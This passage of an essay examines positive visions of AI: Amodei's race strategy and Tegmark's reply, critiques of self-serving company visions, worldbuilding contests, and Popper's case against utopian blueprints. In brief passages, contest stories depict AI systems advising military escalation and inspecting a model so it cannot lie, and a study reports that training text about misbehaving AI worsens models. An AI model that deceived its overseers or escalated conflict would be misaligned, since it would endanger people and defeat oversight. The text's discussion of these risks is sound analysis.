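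China's government, whose restraint matters most, would find this vision hard to share. It would join last, on terms set by others, after they had tried to hold it back. It would also have to believe that a coalition with overwhelming power would keep its promise to share the benefits, although nobody could then enforce it. The coalition could make the promise more credible by handing over some benefits before it had won. In his 2026 list of defences against autocracy, Amodei kept the denial of chips and the military use of AI by democracies but left out the offer of benefits.

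### Tegmark's reply and the best answer to it

The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei's essay within days in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, October 2024). He argues that Amodei's strategy is against America's security interests because machines would be the only winners of a race between the United States and China. He calls it a suicide race, unlike an ordinary arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thinks companies are closer to building AI with general human abilities than to controlling it, and that both countries lose if either builds a system that escapes control.

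A made-up example shows how the temptation to race depends on the winner's chance of keeping control of its AI. Suppose a country values winning the race and keeping control at 10, nobody building such AI at 6, living under a rival's controlled AI at 3, and a loss of control at 0. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win. When the winner has a 90% chance of keeping control, a country can expect 9 from racing alone and 6 from joint restraint, so it is tempted to race. But if both race, each can expect only 5.85, slightly less than if both had held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the chance of control is only 50%, racing alone is worth 5, less than joint restraint, so the countries face only a coordination problem.

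A more attractive prize can undo this. If an inspiring essay about cures and growth leads both governments to value winning at 13, racing alone is worth 6.5 with the same 50% chance of control, and each government is again tempted to race. On these numbers, convincing both governments of the danger would help an agreement more than making the prize more attractive.

Tegmark proposes "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable systems built for particular tasks, which he thinks could deliver most of the benefits without the race. Amodei acknowledges that his best existing example of AI in science, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, is a tool of this kind. But his forecast for biology depends on AI that designs and directs experiments as a human scientist would. If only a general system can do that, tool AI would bring the cures more slowly, and people would have to decide how much delay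 to accept for greater safety.

The best answer to Tegmark comes from Amodei's 2026 essay. He argues that if democracies stopped building powerful AI, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is valuable and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. Denying those countries chips for a few years would give democracies time to build it more carefully. A lead could therefore slow the race rather than speed it up. The leader might also test a powerful system in isolation and show other governments evidence of danger, although this would help only if the isolation held.

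This is a good reply to the assumption that a country in the lead must develop AI as fast as it can. But it depends on somebody making the leading companies use the buffer for safety while they are also racing each other. Amodei wants laws that apply to all of them for this purpose, and admits that American policymakers have largely rejected both chip controls and regulation. A country that tightened its chip controls without such laws would still have the race Tegmark fears, but with a longer lead over other countries. The buffer also doesn't help if AI is so difficult to control that a few extra years would not be enough.

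In a later post, Tegmark describes a division among people who work on AI safety. Those in one camp think superintelligence is inevitable and therefore want their own company or country to build it first. He opposes this camp, and the word "inevitable" matters to other critics too.

### Visions that serve their authors

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, finds it suspicious that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. In an essay summarised in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he argues that people who accept superintelligence as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and leave a small group of technologists to determine the future. Amodei gives this argument some support, since he wrote in 2026 that powerful AI was probably inevitable from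 the invention of the transistor.

The timing of these texts also suggests commercial motives. TechSpot noted that Zuckerberg's letter came out just before Meta's quarterly results and gave few details of products. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train, Fortune (2025) reported. On the day Suleyman announced that these restrictions were changing, he presented humanist superintelligence as the goal of a new team. Many of Altman's statements look like "hustles" or "pitches", according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026). Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* is more sympathetic and treats his essay as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade, but it also calls him "hardly a disinterested observer".

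Scholars of science and technology have a broader theory of how such visions gain power. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009, and in a 2015 book they defined it as a vision of a desirable future that is "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed". People who share such a vision also share ideas about the kind of society that science can support. In their original study of nuclear power, American officials presented the state as a regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. The two states then responded differently to accidents and protests.

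A sociotechnical imaginary is roughly a shared vision of the future that has become part of laws, budgets and official habits. An essay by a company leader isn't one yet. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner calls the groups that promote such early visions "sociotechnical vanguards", and most of their visions never win wide acceptance. The theory focuses on who writes the vision and which institutions adopt it. A government that subsidises data centres because it expects AI to cure cancer has adopted part of a company's vision, even if no voter has read the essay.

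The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, made a similar criticism in 2025. It argued that a new "common sense" makes the present course of AI look inevitable, and essential to American prosperity and dominance, and that the promise of imminent AGI skews debates about AI's current effects on society. For example, a town that objects to a data centre's demand for electricity has to weigh a present harm against a future cure for cancer, and the cure will nearly always seem more important. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* takes this reasoning to its logical conclusion: if AGI could solve every other scientific problem, building it would be the only one that mattered.

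This criticism is strongest against the claim of inevitability, since people who think an outcome is inevitable have no reason to deliberate about it. It is weaker against the promised benefits, because an author who stands to gain can still be right. Biologists can check Amodei's argument about the pace of discovery without knowing who employs him. His interests matter more where readers have to take his word, as with what Anthropic would do if safety became very expensive, and they are a reason to look for things he may have left out. Critics also can't treat every hopeful statement as a sales pitch and every warning as a boast about the product's power, because then nothing a company leader said could count against the charge.

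### Telling a commitment from promotion

Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether a vision commits its author to a real sacrifice. The best evidence would be an action that outsiders can observe and that the author continues as the sacrifice grows.

A company's motive is often hard to infer from a single action, as Zuckerberg's letter shows. He says he wants to put superintelligence in people's hands, and the most direct way for a company to do this is to release its models openly, so that anyone can run them without its permission. Yet he also writes that Meta must be careful about which models it releases openly. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, reads this as a sign that Meta may scale back its open releases. Meta could do so for safety or because it wants to charge for access. It could help show that safety was the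 reason by publishing the tests that showed a model to be dangerous and by withholding the same abilities from paying customers.

Suleyman's promise is easier to test. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that his team will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Microsoft could demonstrate this by holding back a more capable system that was ready to sell because it could not yet control the system well enough. Having a less capable product would not be enough to show this, since a company that is behind its rivals has one anyway.

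Amodei offers more evidence that can be checked, and it is mixed. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That would cost them a great deal, but it would not slow the race, and it gives the recipients an interest in the company's success. He supported laws in California and New York that require large developers to disclose their safety practices. These laws bind Anthropic but exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His campaign for chip controls is weaker evidence, because the controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors more than Anthropic. He also mentions that the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it publicly disagreed with American policy, so the disagreement does not seem to have cost it much.

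OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is closer to the evidence a sceptic should want, but the claim that it was costly comes from OpenAI. An outside auditor with access to the company's plans and accounts could determine how much the pause cost and whether OpenAI had a commercial reason to stop anyway.

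## Worldbuilding contests and calls for hopeful stories

Since 2020, the World Economic Forum, the Future of Life Institute and the Foresight Institute have asked economists, novelists, researchers and amateurs to write visions of a future with AI, as company leaders have also done. Most of these contributors have less to gain commercially than the head of an AI company, so there is less reason to suspect them of advertising. It is harder to say whether their visions could help rivals act together.

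In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the institute, uses *Star Wars* to explain worldbuilding. He points out that the films follow rules. Faster-than-light travel is easy and robots are no smarter than people, and a viewer would be surprised if something from *Star Trek* turned up. A worldbuilder sets rules like these and works out politics, technology and history that fit them.

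Backcasting means reasoning backward from an imagined future to the steps that must have come before it, as Lehman and Ngo did with autonomy. A backcaster asks what must have been true a few years before that future, then a few years before that, until they reach something people could do now.

Aguirre compares society to a person with plans for a career and a family. The plans will go astray, but he thinks the person will end up closer to the life they wanted than somebody who made no plans.

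### The 2022 contest

The Future of Life Institute had four aims for its contest: to get people thinking more positively about the future, to find ideas for its own policy work, to meet new collaborators, and to improve its public messages. Every entry had to be set in 2045, in a world where AGI has existed for at least five years and AI is transforming one sector after another. In this world, the United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising. There has been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looks bright.

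Entrants submitted four things:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one figure, such as a change in GDP, for each year
- two short stories about a day in somebody's life in 2045
- answers to 14 questions, including how their world kept AGI safe and how it avoided an arms race
- a piece of art, music or video

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries took part in its contest, and the institute chose 20 finalists. The prize fund was up to $100,000, with $20,000 for the winner and larger prizes for teams.

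### One world from start to finish

The Future of Life Institute's podcast series *Imagine A World* (2023) covers eight of the entries. Its first episode is about "Peace Through Prophecy" by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, which won a second prize. The story begins in 2024, when China encourages its local governments to automate paperwork with AI. Most provinces make mild reforms, but a few successfully experiment with letting AI models adjust tax rates or with combining AI and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

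Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* summarises the next step, in which reforms spread between countries because each wants to grow faster than its rivals. In the United States, Congress stops passing laws directly and instead maintains an index of measures such as life expectancy and GDP. A proposed law takes effect if traders in a prediction market expect it to raise the index.

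Despite better government, states enter an arms race in the 2030s. They rush to nationalise the leading AI laboratories, and their armed forces come to depend on AI. In 2038, AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea react to ambiguous manoeuvres by advising their own forces to take up more aggressive positions, and each move provokes another. For about a day, the United States and China each believe that the other is invading. High-level talks end the crisis, but it frightens leaders and voters into making AI safety their first concern. Under the Delhi Accords of 2040, governments merge the top AI projects into one international programme, control the supply of chips and suppress advanced research elsewhere. By 2045, near-human AI systems are widely available, while the most capable ones stay in secure laboratories.

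The story can be read backwards as a backcast. For AGI to be under control in 2045, rival powers must already have agreed on limits, and something must have frightened them all at once into agreeing. For their governments to have responded well, when so many responded badly to COVID-19, they must already have had better ways of making decisions. For those methods to have spread, some government must have tried them on a small scale and benefited. A province or city could take that first step today.

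However, every step has to work. If each of the four had a 50% chance, the chance of all four working would be about 6%. Adding detail makes a future easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. In a comment under the Future of Life Institute's announcement, Wagner admitted that he had made the adoption of prediction markets sound effortless in his story, although he considers better government a long shot.

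### What brings rivals together in other winning worlds

Mako Yass won first prize with "To Light", in which drones shaped like doves deliver a medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. In his story, rivals cooperate because of what an inspection of an AI system reveals. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine*, Yass proposes that researchers learn to find and decode what an AI system knows without going through the part of it that communicates with people. They could then question it without its knowing, so it would have no chance to lie. The podcast's host imagines a team reporting that its new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. In the story, the shock of such a finding leads countries to form a worldwide alliance for building safe AI. Lightweight virtual-reality glasses also help rivals cooperate, because people spend most of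 their day in shared virtual rooms, where they meet members of rival organisations as easily as their own colleagues. Yass thinks people probably could not build such an alliance yet.

"Core Central", which also won a second prize, came from seven researchers at two centres in Cambridge, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes a supercomputer under Antarctica that directs smaller AI systems around the world. Some governments use the system in their decision-making because it is useful, and it looks for choices that are fair to all of them. Other governments see the benefits and join. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, one team member calls this "almost like an unintentional cooperation". By the end of the timeline, countries are about to vote on merging into a single state. The team's spokesman concedes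 that such a state could become totalitarian. As a safeguard, the story includes a United Nations agency whose human and AI officers check that the system considers many cultures' values.

Governments in this world cooperate through an AI system that is already safe enough to trust, so the most dangerous part of the race is over before they start cooperating. The Cambridge team says a vast increase in funding for alignment research, from the late 2020s onwards, mattered more than the UN agency. Rivals hoping to follow this path would therefore have to fund that research before they had the system to help them agree.

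Rivals cooperate out of fear in two of these three worlds and for their own advantage in the third, rather than because they already share a picture of a good future. Hope plays a part in Wagner's world, but only after the near-war of 2038, when the superpowers also reason that a good future would be too strange for anyone to count as its winner. It is striking that leading entrants in a contest for positive visions relied on fear and self-interest to get governments to agree, though stories are not evidence about how real governments behave.

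"Hall of Mirrors", by Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, won a third prize. In the story, DeepMind keeps the world's only AGI in quarantine and releases little more than its music and a few books, while lesser AI systems divide the public into groups that no longer agree on what is real. Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought even this story relied on too much luck.

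Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it carefully enough to have any real chance of survival. His best guess was that humanity would survive because AGI would develop much more slowly. He could not write that story for the contest because its rules required AGI to exist by 2040.

### Rules that require a happy ending

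Readers of the Future of Life Institute's announcement immediately objected to the rules. Several thought that AGI would overturn the balance of power well within five years, so no plausible story could meet the conditions. One organiser replied that rapid change was not guaranteed, and that they had kept the rest of the world familiar to vary one thing at a time. Aguirre acknowledged a tension between such a powerful technology and such a recognisable world, but considered resolving it part of the entrants' job.

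The commenter kokotajlod made a more damaging objection. He asked readers to imagine a January 2020 contest for optimistic stories about COVID-19. Writers would have made the virus less infectious, masks more effective and the public more obedient, and a government that planned around those stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to hurt people but too weak to stop the disease. In the same way, he expected entrants to assume that AI is easy to control. He thought they should be free to propose very difficult actions but not to change facts that nobody can alter. The organiser agreed that stories are more useful when things go well through people's choices than through luck, and said the institute would consider changing the rules to emphasise this. Wagner later found that many contestants did not seem to realise that making AI safe was hard.

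Entrants had to explain how their world avoided wars and arms races. But every entry had to end with rivals at peace and AGI under control, so readers could not learn from the contest how often a proposed mechanism would fail. Like the typewriter and diesel studies that Mauz criticised, the contest included only successes. A companion contest could have given teams the winning timelines and offered a prize for the most convincing account of how each would fail.

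### The World Economic Forum's six visions of work

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and Charles-Edouard Bouée launched the World Economic Forum's Positive AI Economic Futures project in April 2020. Russell assumed that AI will eventually do most of what people now call work. In *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?*, Russell (2020) worried that even a rich world might leave people feeling like passengers on a cruise ship. He thought writers had paid less attention to good outcomes than to painful transitions.

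Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop* describes one of the project's events, which had about 90 participants. Small groups first listed what AI would make abundant and what would become scarce as a result, just as abundant information has made attention scarce. They then chose goals for society and passed them to another group, which looked for ways pursuing them could go wrong. Next they wrote four newspaper headlines, about an obstacle, an advance, a setback and a final success. While the groups were designing institutions for their world, the organisers announced an earthquake and asked how those institutions would cope. Finally, each participant played a person living in that future and discussed whether life there had meaning.

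*6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) reports that more than 150 experts contributed to the project's workshops and interviews. *Positive AI Economic Futures* (Catenacci, 2022) summarises the main difficulty with each of the six resulting visions.

| Vision | What happens | Main difficulty | Suggested policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared economic prosperity | Countries share the gains of an economy ten times larger | A few billionaires may own nearly everything | Global taxes, redistribution |
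| Realigned companies | Large companies build AI that benefits humanity | AI concentrates wealth and power | New ownership structures, antitrust law |
| Flexible labour markets | People move into new occupations | Those who lose jobs are often the least able to take new ones | Retraining, stronger safety nets |
| Human-centric AI | Society rejects excessive automation | Taxes currently favour automation | Taxes on automation, rewards for technology that helps workers |
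| Fulfilling jobs | Machines take the dangerous and dull tasks | AI could also make jobs worse, through surveillance and harsh targets | Stronger unions, workers on company boards |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | People find meaning in unpaid activities | Life without work may feel pointless | Universal basic income |

The participants disagreed most about whether people should still have jobs. One camp wanted AI to free people from work and usually favoured a universal basic income. The other saw a basic income as an admission of failure, because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer. This camp expected people to earn a living from services that others prefer to get from a human, such as therapy, tutoring and coaching. The two camps would want different policies. For example, taxing automation protects jobs but delays a world in which nobody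 needs a job.

Russell and Susskind call the lack of consensus on a target one of the greatest obstacles to action. But they conclude that education and science need radical change whichever camp is right, either to prepare people for lives without jobs or to make them much better at caring for one another. They add that society has to distribute the gains fairly. If they are right, people who want opposite futures could still support some of the same reforms, as long as the details suited both.

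### Foresight's two pathways

The Foresight Institute runs the Existential Hope programme, whose 2023 workshop produced the vision of flying electric bicycles mentioned earlier. In February 2025 it began a course in worldbuilding and backcasting, in which students design their own scenarios for 2035, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology*. That August, Foresight published AI Pathways, which describes two futures. In the first, people rely on tool AI, the controllable systems that Tegmark recommends. The second follows "d/acc", an approach that speeds up decentralised, democratic and defensive technologies.

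Both are alternatives to the current race to AGI. In the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers, who runs the programme, discusses how people might combine them and how much speed they would give up for safety.

Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenarios as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements. Foresight also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about key milestones in the scenarios, with $5,000 in prizes for comments. This improves on a contest that is judged once and then closed, because forecasters can point out which steps look unlikely, and later events can show whether the forecasters were right. If they gave a key agreement between states only a 5% chance, supporters of that pathway would know to work on making the agreement more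 likely or look for another route.

### Are most stories about AI dystopian?

The call for hopeful fiction rests on the claim that media depictions of the future are "overwhelmingly dystopian", as the Future of Life Institute puts it. The institute worries that vivid pictures of disaster make people reject a technology altogether because harm is possible, however improbable. It also thinks people need to hear about the benefits, because reassurance about reducing the danger gives them no reason to accept any risk. It considered working with screenwriters and film-makers to spread the winning worlds. The World Economic Forum's project planned a short-film competition with the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize contests.

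The institute gives no count of stories to support its claim, but it might be true of fiction because stories need conflict. The organisers of the World Economic Forum workshop found that good futures can feel boring for this reason. When asked for examples of stories that helped people work towards a good future, Yass could not think of many. Wagner was surprised that so many contest entries were gloomy about giant corporations and the climate, even though the rules asked for a bright future.

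News coverage has been more cheerful. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) studied 30 years of New York Times articles and found that discussion of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although fears of losing control had grown. The premise is therefore plausible for films and novels but doubtful for the media as a whole, though the study predates ChatGPT and the balance may have changed since.

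Dystopian films may also teach people to fear the wrong thing. Yass says that film-makers show armies of robots because they can tell a longer story if humans have a fighting chance. He worries more about a system that does not care about people and destroys their habitat for its own purposes, as humans have done to other species, but that would make a short story. A realistic disaster story might therefore do as much for safety as a hopeful one. Experiments on persuasion could test whether hope in particular makes people act.

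Stories might also affect AI systems directly, because developers train these systems on enormous amounts of human writing. Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of artificial text about AI. Extra documents about AI behaving badly made the models behave worse, while extra documents about AI behaving well cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This is good evidence that training text about AI affects how models behave, though the models were small by current standards. Developers can also generate such documents themselves, so the result is a weaker reason for novelists to write hopeful stories than it might seem.

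### What the organisers measured

The organisers of these exercises mostly report how many people took part and how much they liked it. Techdirt calls the feedback on its workshop "astounding". Yass found worldbuilding useful for making ambitious ideas feel possible, and Vassar said it made some of his thinking more concrete. Both men won prizes, so they are probably not typical of the 352 entrants.

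The strongest claim of an effect on policy comes from the Future of Life Institute, which says that several of its initiatives began at a worldbuilding event in 2019. It does not name the initiatives in its announcement or say what they achieved. Even if the claim is right, it shows only that worldbuilding gave ideas to an organisation that already worked on AI safety, which is easier than changing the plans of a government or a company. None of the organisers' accounts compares participants' views before and after an exercise, or traces a law, grant or company decision to one of the imagined worlds.

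Foresight could test its course cheaply if it had more applicants than places. It could choose students by lottery and ask all applicants the same questions a year later, including whether they had changed jobs, given money or worked with somebody they used to oppose. A difference between the applicants who were admitted and those who were not would show how the course had affected individuals. To learn whether worldbuilding helps rivals coordinate, an organiser would have to bring together people from competing laboratories or governments and see whether they reached agreements that similar groups without the exercise did not.

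## Popper's case against blueprints

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) thought it dangerous in politics to reason as contest entrants do when they imagine a good 2045 and work back to the present. While teaching in New Zealand in the late 1930s and early 1940s, he began two works on the ideas he blamed for totalitarian government, and later called them his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) deals mainly with the methods of social science. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) traces totalitarian thinking back to Plato. His 1947 Brussels lecture, *Utopia and Violence*, makes the case against utopian politics more briefly.

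Popper criticizes an argument that many people would accept. According to this argument, a rational action serves an aim, so people have to know their aim before they can choose sensible means, and they must not mistake a step on the way for the aim itself. The final aim in politics is the best possible society, so politicians should describe that society, at least in outline, before they decide what to do. Popper calls this approach *utopian social engineering*, the rebuilding of a whole society according to a blueprint. Lehman and Ngo's method also starts from the desired result, although they apply it to single products and schools.

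Popper agrees that an action is rational only in relation to some aim, but denies that the aim has to be a final state of society. Someone who builds a hospital to fight an epidemic also has an aim.

### From rival ideals to force

Popper's argument about violence begins with the limits of science. People can learn from physics how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but not which of them they ought to build. Nor can any evidence prove to someone who loves violence that a peaceful life is better. Two groups with different ideal societies may therefore never agree, however long they talk, and Popper compares their quarrel to one between religions. Each group also believes that it cannot act rationally until the ideal is settled, so it has to win the other over or crush it. Building the ideal society will take a long time, so the winners have to keep everyone loyal to the same ideal. They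 end up suppressing criticism and, as far as they can, even the memory of other ideals. Popper counts propaganda among their violent methods.

*Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism* (2018) breaks Popper's argument into assumptions about plurality, conflict and irrationality. Roughly, people have different ultimate ends, those ends sometimes conflict, and reason cannot settle the conflict. These assumptions alone don't lead to violence, because people with incompatible ends often bargain. Popper says that when interests clash, a reasonable compromise is the alternative to destroying the other side. His conclusion that utopianism leads to violence follows only for people who refuse to act until everybody has the same goal, or who think half of their ideal is worth nothing.

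In an extreme example from Plato's *Republic*, the philosophers who found the ideal city begin, like painters, by cleaning their canvas. They send everyone older than ten out to the country and raise the remaining children in their own way. *The Open Society and Its Enemies* objects that a painter stands outside the picture, whereas reformers are part of the society they want to wipe clean, and so are their helpers, plans and standards of decency.

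### Why the planners cannot find their mistakes

A well-meaning ruler would face a different problem. Popper thinks a plan for a whole society needs a strong central government run by a few people, and is therefore likely to lead to dictatorship. Rebuilding society will inconvenience many people for years, and the ruler will have to ignore many of their complaints to get anything done. But some of those complaints accurately report failures, and officials who silence the unreasonable ones will silence the reasonable ones too. The ruler then has no way to find out whether the plan is helping anyone.

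Planners can also go wrong by measuring the wrong thing. *The Open Society as an Enemy* (Alexander, 2024) describes how Soviet planners predicted the number of deaths in an area and ordered that many coffins, so workers might have to finish 1,000 coffins in a year when only 800 people had died. Officials judged factories by how much raw material they used, so sofas grew bigger and chandeliers became so heavy that they were at risk of falling from the ceiling. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained about this in 1957, but his remedy was to introduce prices that the planners would also set.

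Even a government that welcomed criticism would struggle to learn from it after changing everything at once. Suppose the government reforms schools, taxes, courts and hospitals in the same year, and crime then rises. Any of the four reforms could be responsible, or several together, or none. If it had reformed only the schools, it would have far fewer explanations to rule out. Popper therefore thinks people learn most when they alter one institution at a time. He concedes that an engineer can design a whole factory on paper, but only because other engineers have already built and corrected many smaller machines, and nobody has comparable experience of designing societies.

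*The Poverty of Historicism* adds that utopians may try to change the people when the plan does not suit them. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes, explains that this removes any test of success. If the residents of a planned town are miserable, for example, planners who always blame them for failing to adapt will never discover a fault in the town. People also become attached to a plan they have suffered for, and powerful groups come to depend on its success, so few of those in charge want to hear that it was a mistake.

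### Changing ideals and the people who pay

Carrying out a plan for a whole society takes longer than one leader's career. Alexander compares it to the Elizabeth line, a 42-kilometre London railway first proposed in 1919 and opened in 2022. If the next leader wants a different society, the public has made its sacrifices for nothing.

People's ideals change as they live through an upheaval and learn from it, so keeping the same leader would not solve the problem. If the goal changes partway through, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one. People can then change direction and run the same risk again, or their rulers can hold them to the old ideal by force. Popper thinks utopians could escape this only if there were one unchanging ideal, and rational methods for discovering both it and the best means of reaching it. He adds that even Plato relied on intuition to find the ideal.

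Popper also has a moral objection, which would apply even if the plan worked. The people who rebuild society bear the hardship, and later generations receive the benefits. He holds that nobody may treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, however happy or numerous they are. In his view, all generations have an equal right to consideration, but people's immediate duties are to the present generation and the next.

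This puts Popper at odds with a simple reading of MacAskill's calculation, in which expected value is the only standard and a large enough gain in the far future could outweigh almost any present loss. A defender of MacAskill can answer that the calculation is about where to direct effort and does not require making living people miserable. Popper's rule permits much of this effort. A government can tax people modestly to fund research into future dangers without sacrificing a generation.

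### Fighting concrete evils

Popper's alternative is *piecemeal social engineering*, which means limited reforms that people can test and reverse. These reforms target *concrete evils*, particular harms that people suffer now, such as poverty, disease and illiteracy. In *Utopia and Violence* he recommends attacking them directly, for instance with a minimum income for everybody or hospitals and medical schools. He wants reformers to choose the evil they consider most urgent and patiently persuade others that they can get rid of it, while leaving happiness to private life.

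Popper expects people to agree more easily about evils than about ideals. People who suffer can describe what is wrong, and others can hardly claim they would want to change places with them, but no one can describe an ideal society from experience. A plan for unemployment insurance is also easier to judge than a plan for a whole society, and if it fails, the damage is limited and people can adjust it. Because the risks are lower, people have less reason to fight over it. Reformers can also start immediately, whereas people who are waiting for the right conditions to build utopia may keep putting off action.

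These reasons are plausible, but Popper presents the result as a familiar fact and gives no systematic evidence for it. Surveys can test whether it is true of AI. His reasons are also better grounds for expecting agreement about evils than about remedies. Nearly everyone thinks unemployment is bad, yet political parties have argued for generations about whether public spending, lower taxes or weaker labour laws would reduce it.

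Choosing the most urgent evil is partly a choice of ends. One government may fear unemployment from AI most, while another fears that a rival country will build powerful AI first, and these fears require different policies. Cornelissen (2014) makes a related criticism in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*. Popper strictly separates facts, which science can test, from decisions, which it cannot. But piecemeal reformers have to defend their ends as well as their means, which requires a broader idea of rationality than his theory allows. Cornelissen concludes that the line between piecemeal and utopian engineering is hard to maintain.

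If reason can help people choose between evils, it may also help them choose between ideals. Popper partly grants this, since he says argument can be very helpful when people decide on aims, even though it can't prove those aims right. Arguments about evils still have a real advantage because they can draw on what victims report, but the difference is one of degree.

### What Popper did not say

Popper thought politicians could keep their ideals. In chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he writes that a piecemeal reformer "may or may not have a blueprint of society before his mind", and may hope that humanity will one day achieve perfection. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes a similar passage from *The Poverty of Historicism*, in which the piecemeal engineer may "cherish some ideals" about society as a whole. Such reformers still make small adjustments and keep correcting them.

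Popper also thought that reforms could be ambitious. He pointed out that people had once dismissed civil peace within a state as impossible, and he thought that institutions to prevent armed aggression between states were "not even a very difficult problem". That looks far too optimistic after eighty more years of wars. An international body that inspected AI laboratories for dangerous systems could count as a piecemeal reform, because it would be a single institution aimed at a particular harm.

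In a 1940 lecture containing an early version of the chapter, Popper says he is defending piecemeal politicians without fully defending those who pride themselves on being realists. Opponents accuse these realists of having no principles and following the line of least resistance. *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022) reproduces the lecture, partly to warn programmers who want to scrap working software and start again.

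Popper was less tolerant of people who try to spread an ideal. In *Utopia and Violence*, he tells those who feel indebted to an inspiring vision not to think it their "mission to open the eyes of others to its beauty". He says people know ideal goods only from their own dreams and those of poets and prophets, so they can proclaim such goods but not discuss them.

This warning applies directly to anyone who publishes a positive vision of AI, but Popper overstates it. People do discuss such visions, as Tegmark's reply to Amodei shows, and Popper himself argues at length about ends in the lecture.

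### When a vision is only published

Popper was writing about rulers who have a plan and the power to carry it out. A speech printed in The New York Review of Books blames the devastation of a society under Communism on an "enforced vision". Most of Popper's arguments depend on that enforcement, and publishing an end-state vision of AI doesn't force anyone to follow it.

Popper's argument about force therefore does not apply to merely publishing an essay. A reader who dislikes Zuckerberg's picture of personal superintelligence can ignore it, and Zuckerberg has no need to suppress other pictures. The argument does apply to the strong claim that AI safety needs a shared picture. If that were true, everyone with a different picture would be an obstacle to safety, and supporters would have to persuade them, pressure them or give up on joint action. Amodei's entente strategy includes such pressure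 on countries that reject its terms. The weak claim is much less open to this objection, because under it people can cooperate for their own reasons.

Publication normally invites criticism, so Popper's worry about silenced complaints is also weaker here. That worry applies again when the author has the power to build what the essay describes. AI companies can start building what they envision without winning an election, and they control much of what outsiders learn about the results. Popper wrote mainly about the state, but in a passage Cornelissen quotes, he calls all power dangerous, including economic power. His reasoning is a good argument for outside evaluators who can examine a company's systems and publish what they find.

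An essay doesn't change institutions, so it doesn't make causes and effects hard to separate. Rapid progress in AI could do so even if nobody had a blueprint. If AI transformed medicine, office work, schools and armies within a few years, governments would find it hard to work out which change had caused which problem. Here Popper's argument is a reason to slow the transition rather than to stop describing its destination. A company could follow his advice by releasing a new system to one profession first and watching the results before offering it to others.

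Authors can easily revise an essay when their ideals change, as Amodei did when he became more pessimistic about work. Revising a vision is harder once investors, laws and data centres depend on it. It would be hardest if developers built one fixed idea of the good into AI systems that people could no longer correct. This difficulty of revision is one of Popper's strongest arguments against end-state visions of AI, and visions that specify a fair process are partly an attempt to answer it.

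The objection to **sacrificing the present** grows stronger as a vision succeeds, because supporters want the vision to make people accept hardship. Both caution and haste can harm people now alive. Popper's principle does not determine which risk to take, but under it nobody can justify either one by the happiness of distant generations. He also thinks that a concrete and achievable aim can justify temporary measures that a distant ideal cannot. A six-month delay to repair a known fault fits that description better than an open-ended race towards abundance. But most of the company leaders promise results within ten or twenty years, so many of the people who would bear the hardship would also enjoy the benefits.

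Popper's attack on historicism applies even to a vision that nobody enforces, because it concerns what an author claims to know. Historicism is the belief that history follows laws towards a necessary end. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper replies that new knowledge affects how societies develop, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of history. This argument counts against the claim that powerful AI is inevitable, but much less against a guess about what could happen if everything goes right. It also leaves room for limited forecasts, since an engineer may have good reason to expect cheaper computer chips next year without knowing exactly how somebody will make them.

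### Evils that have not happened yet

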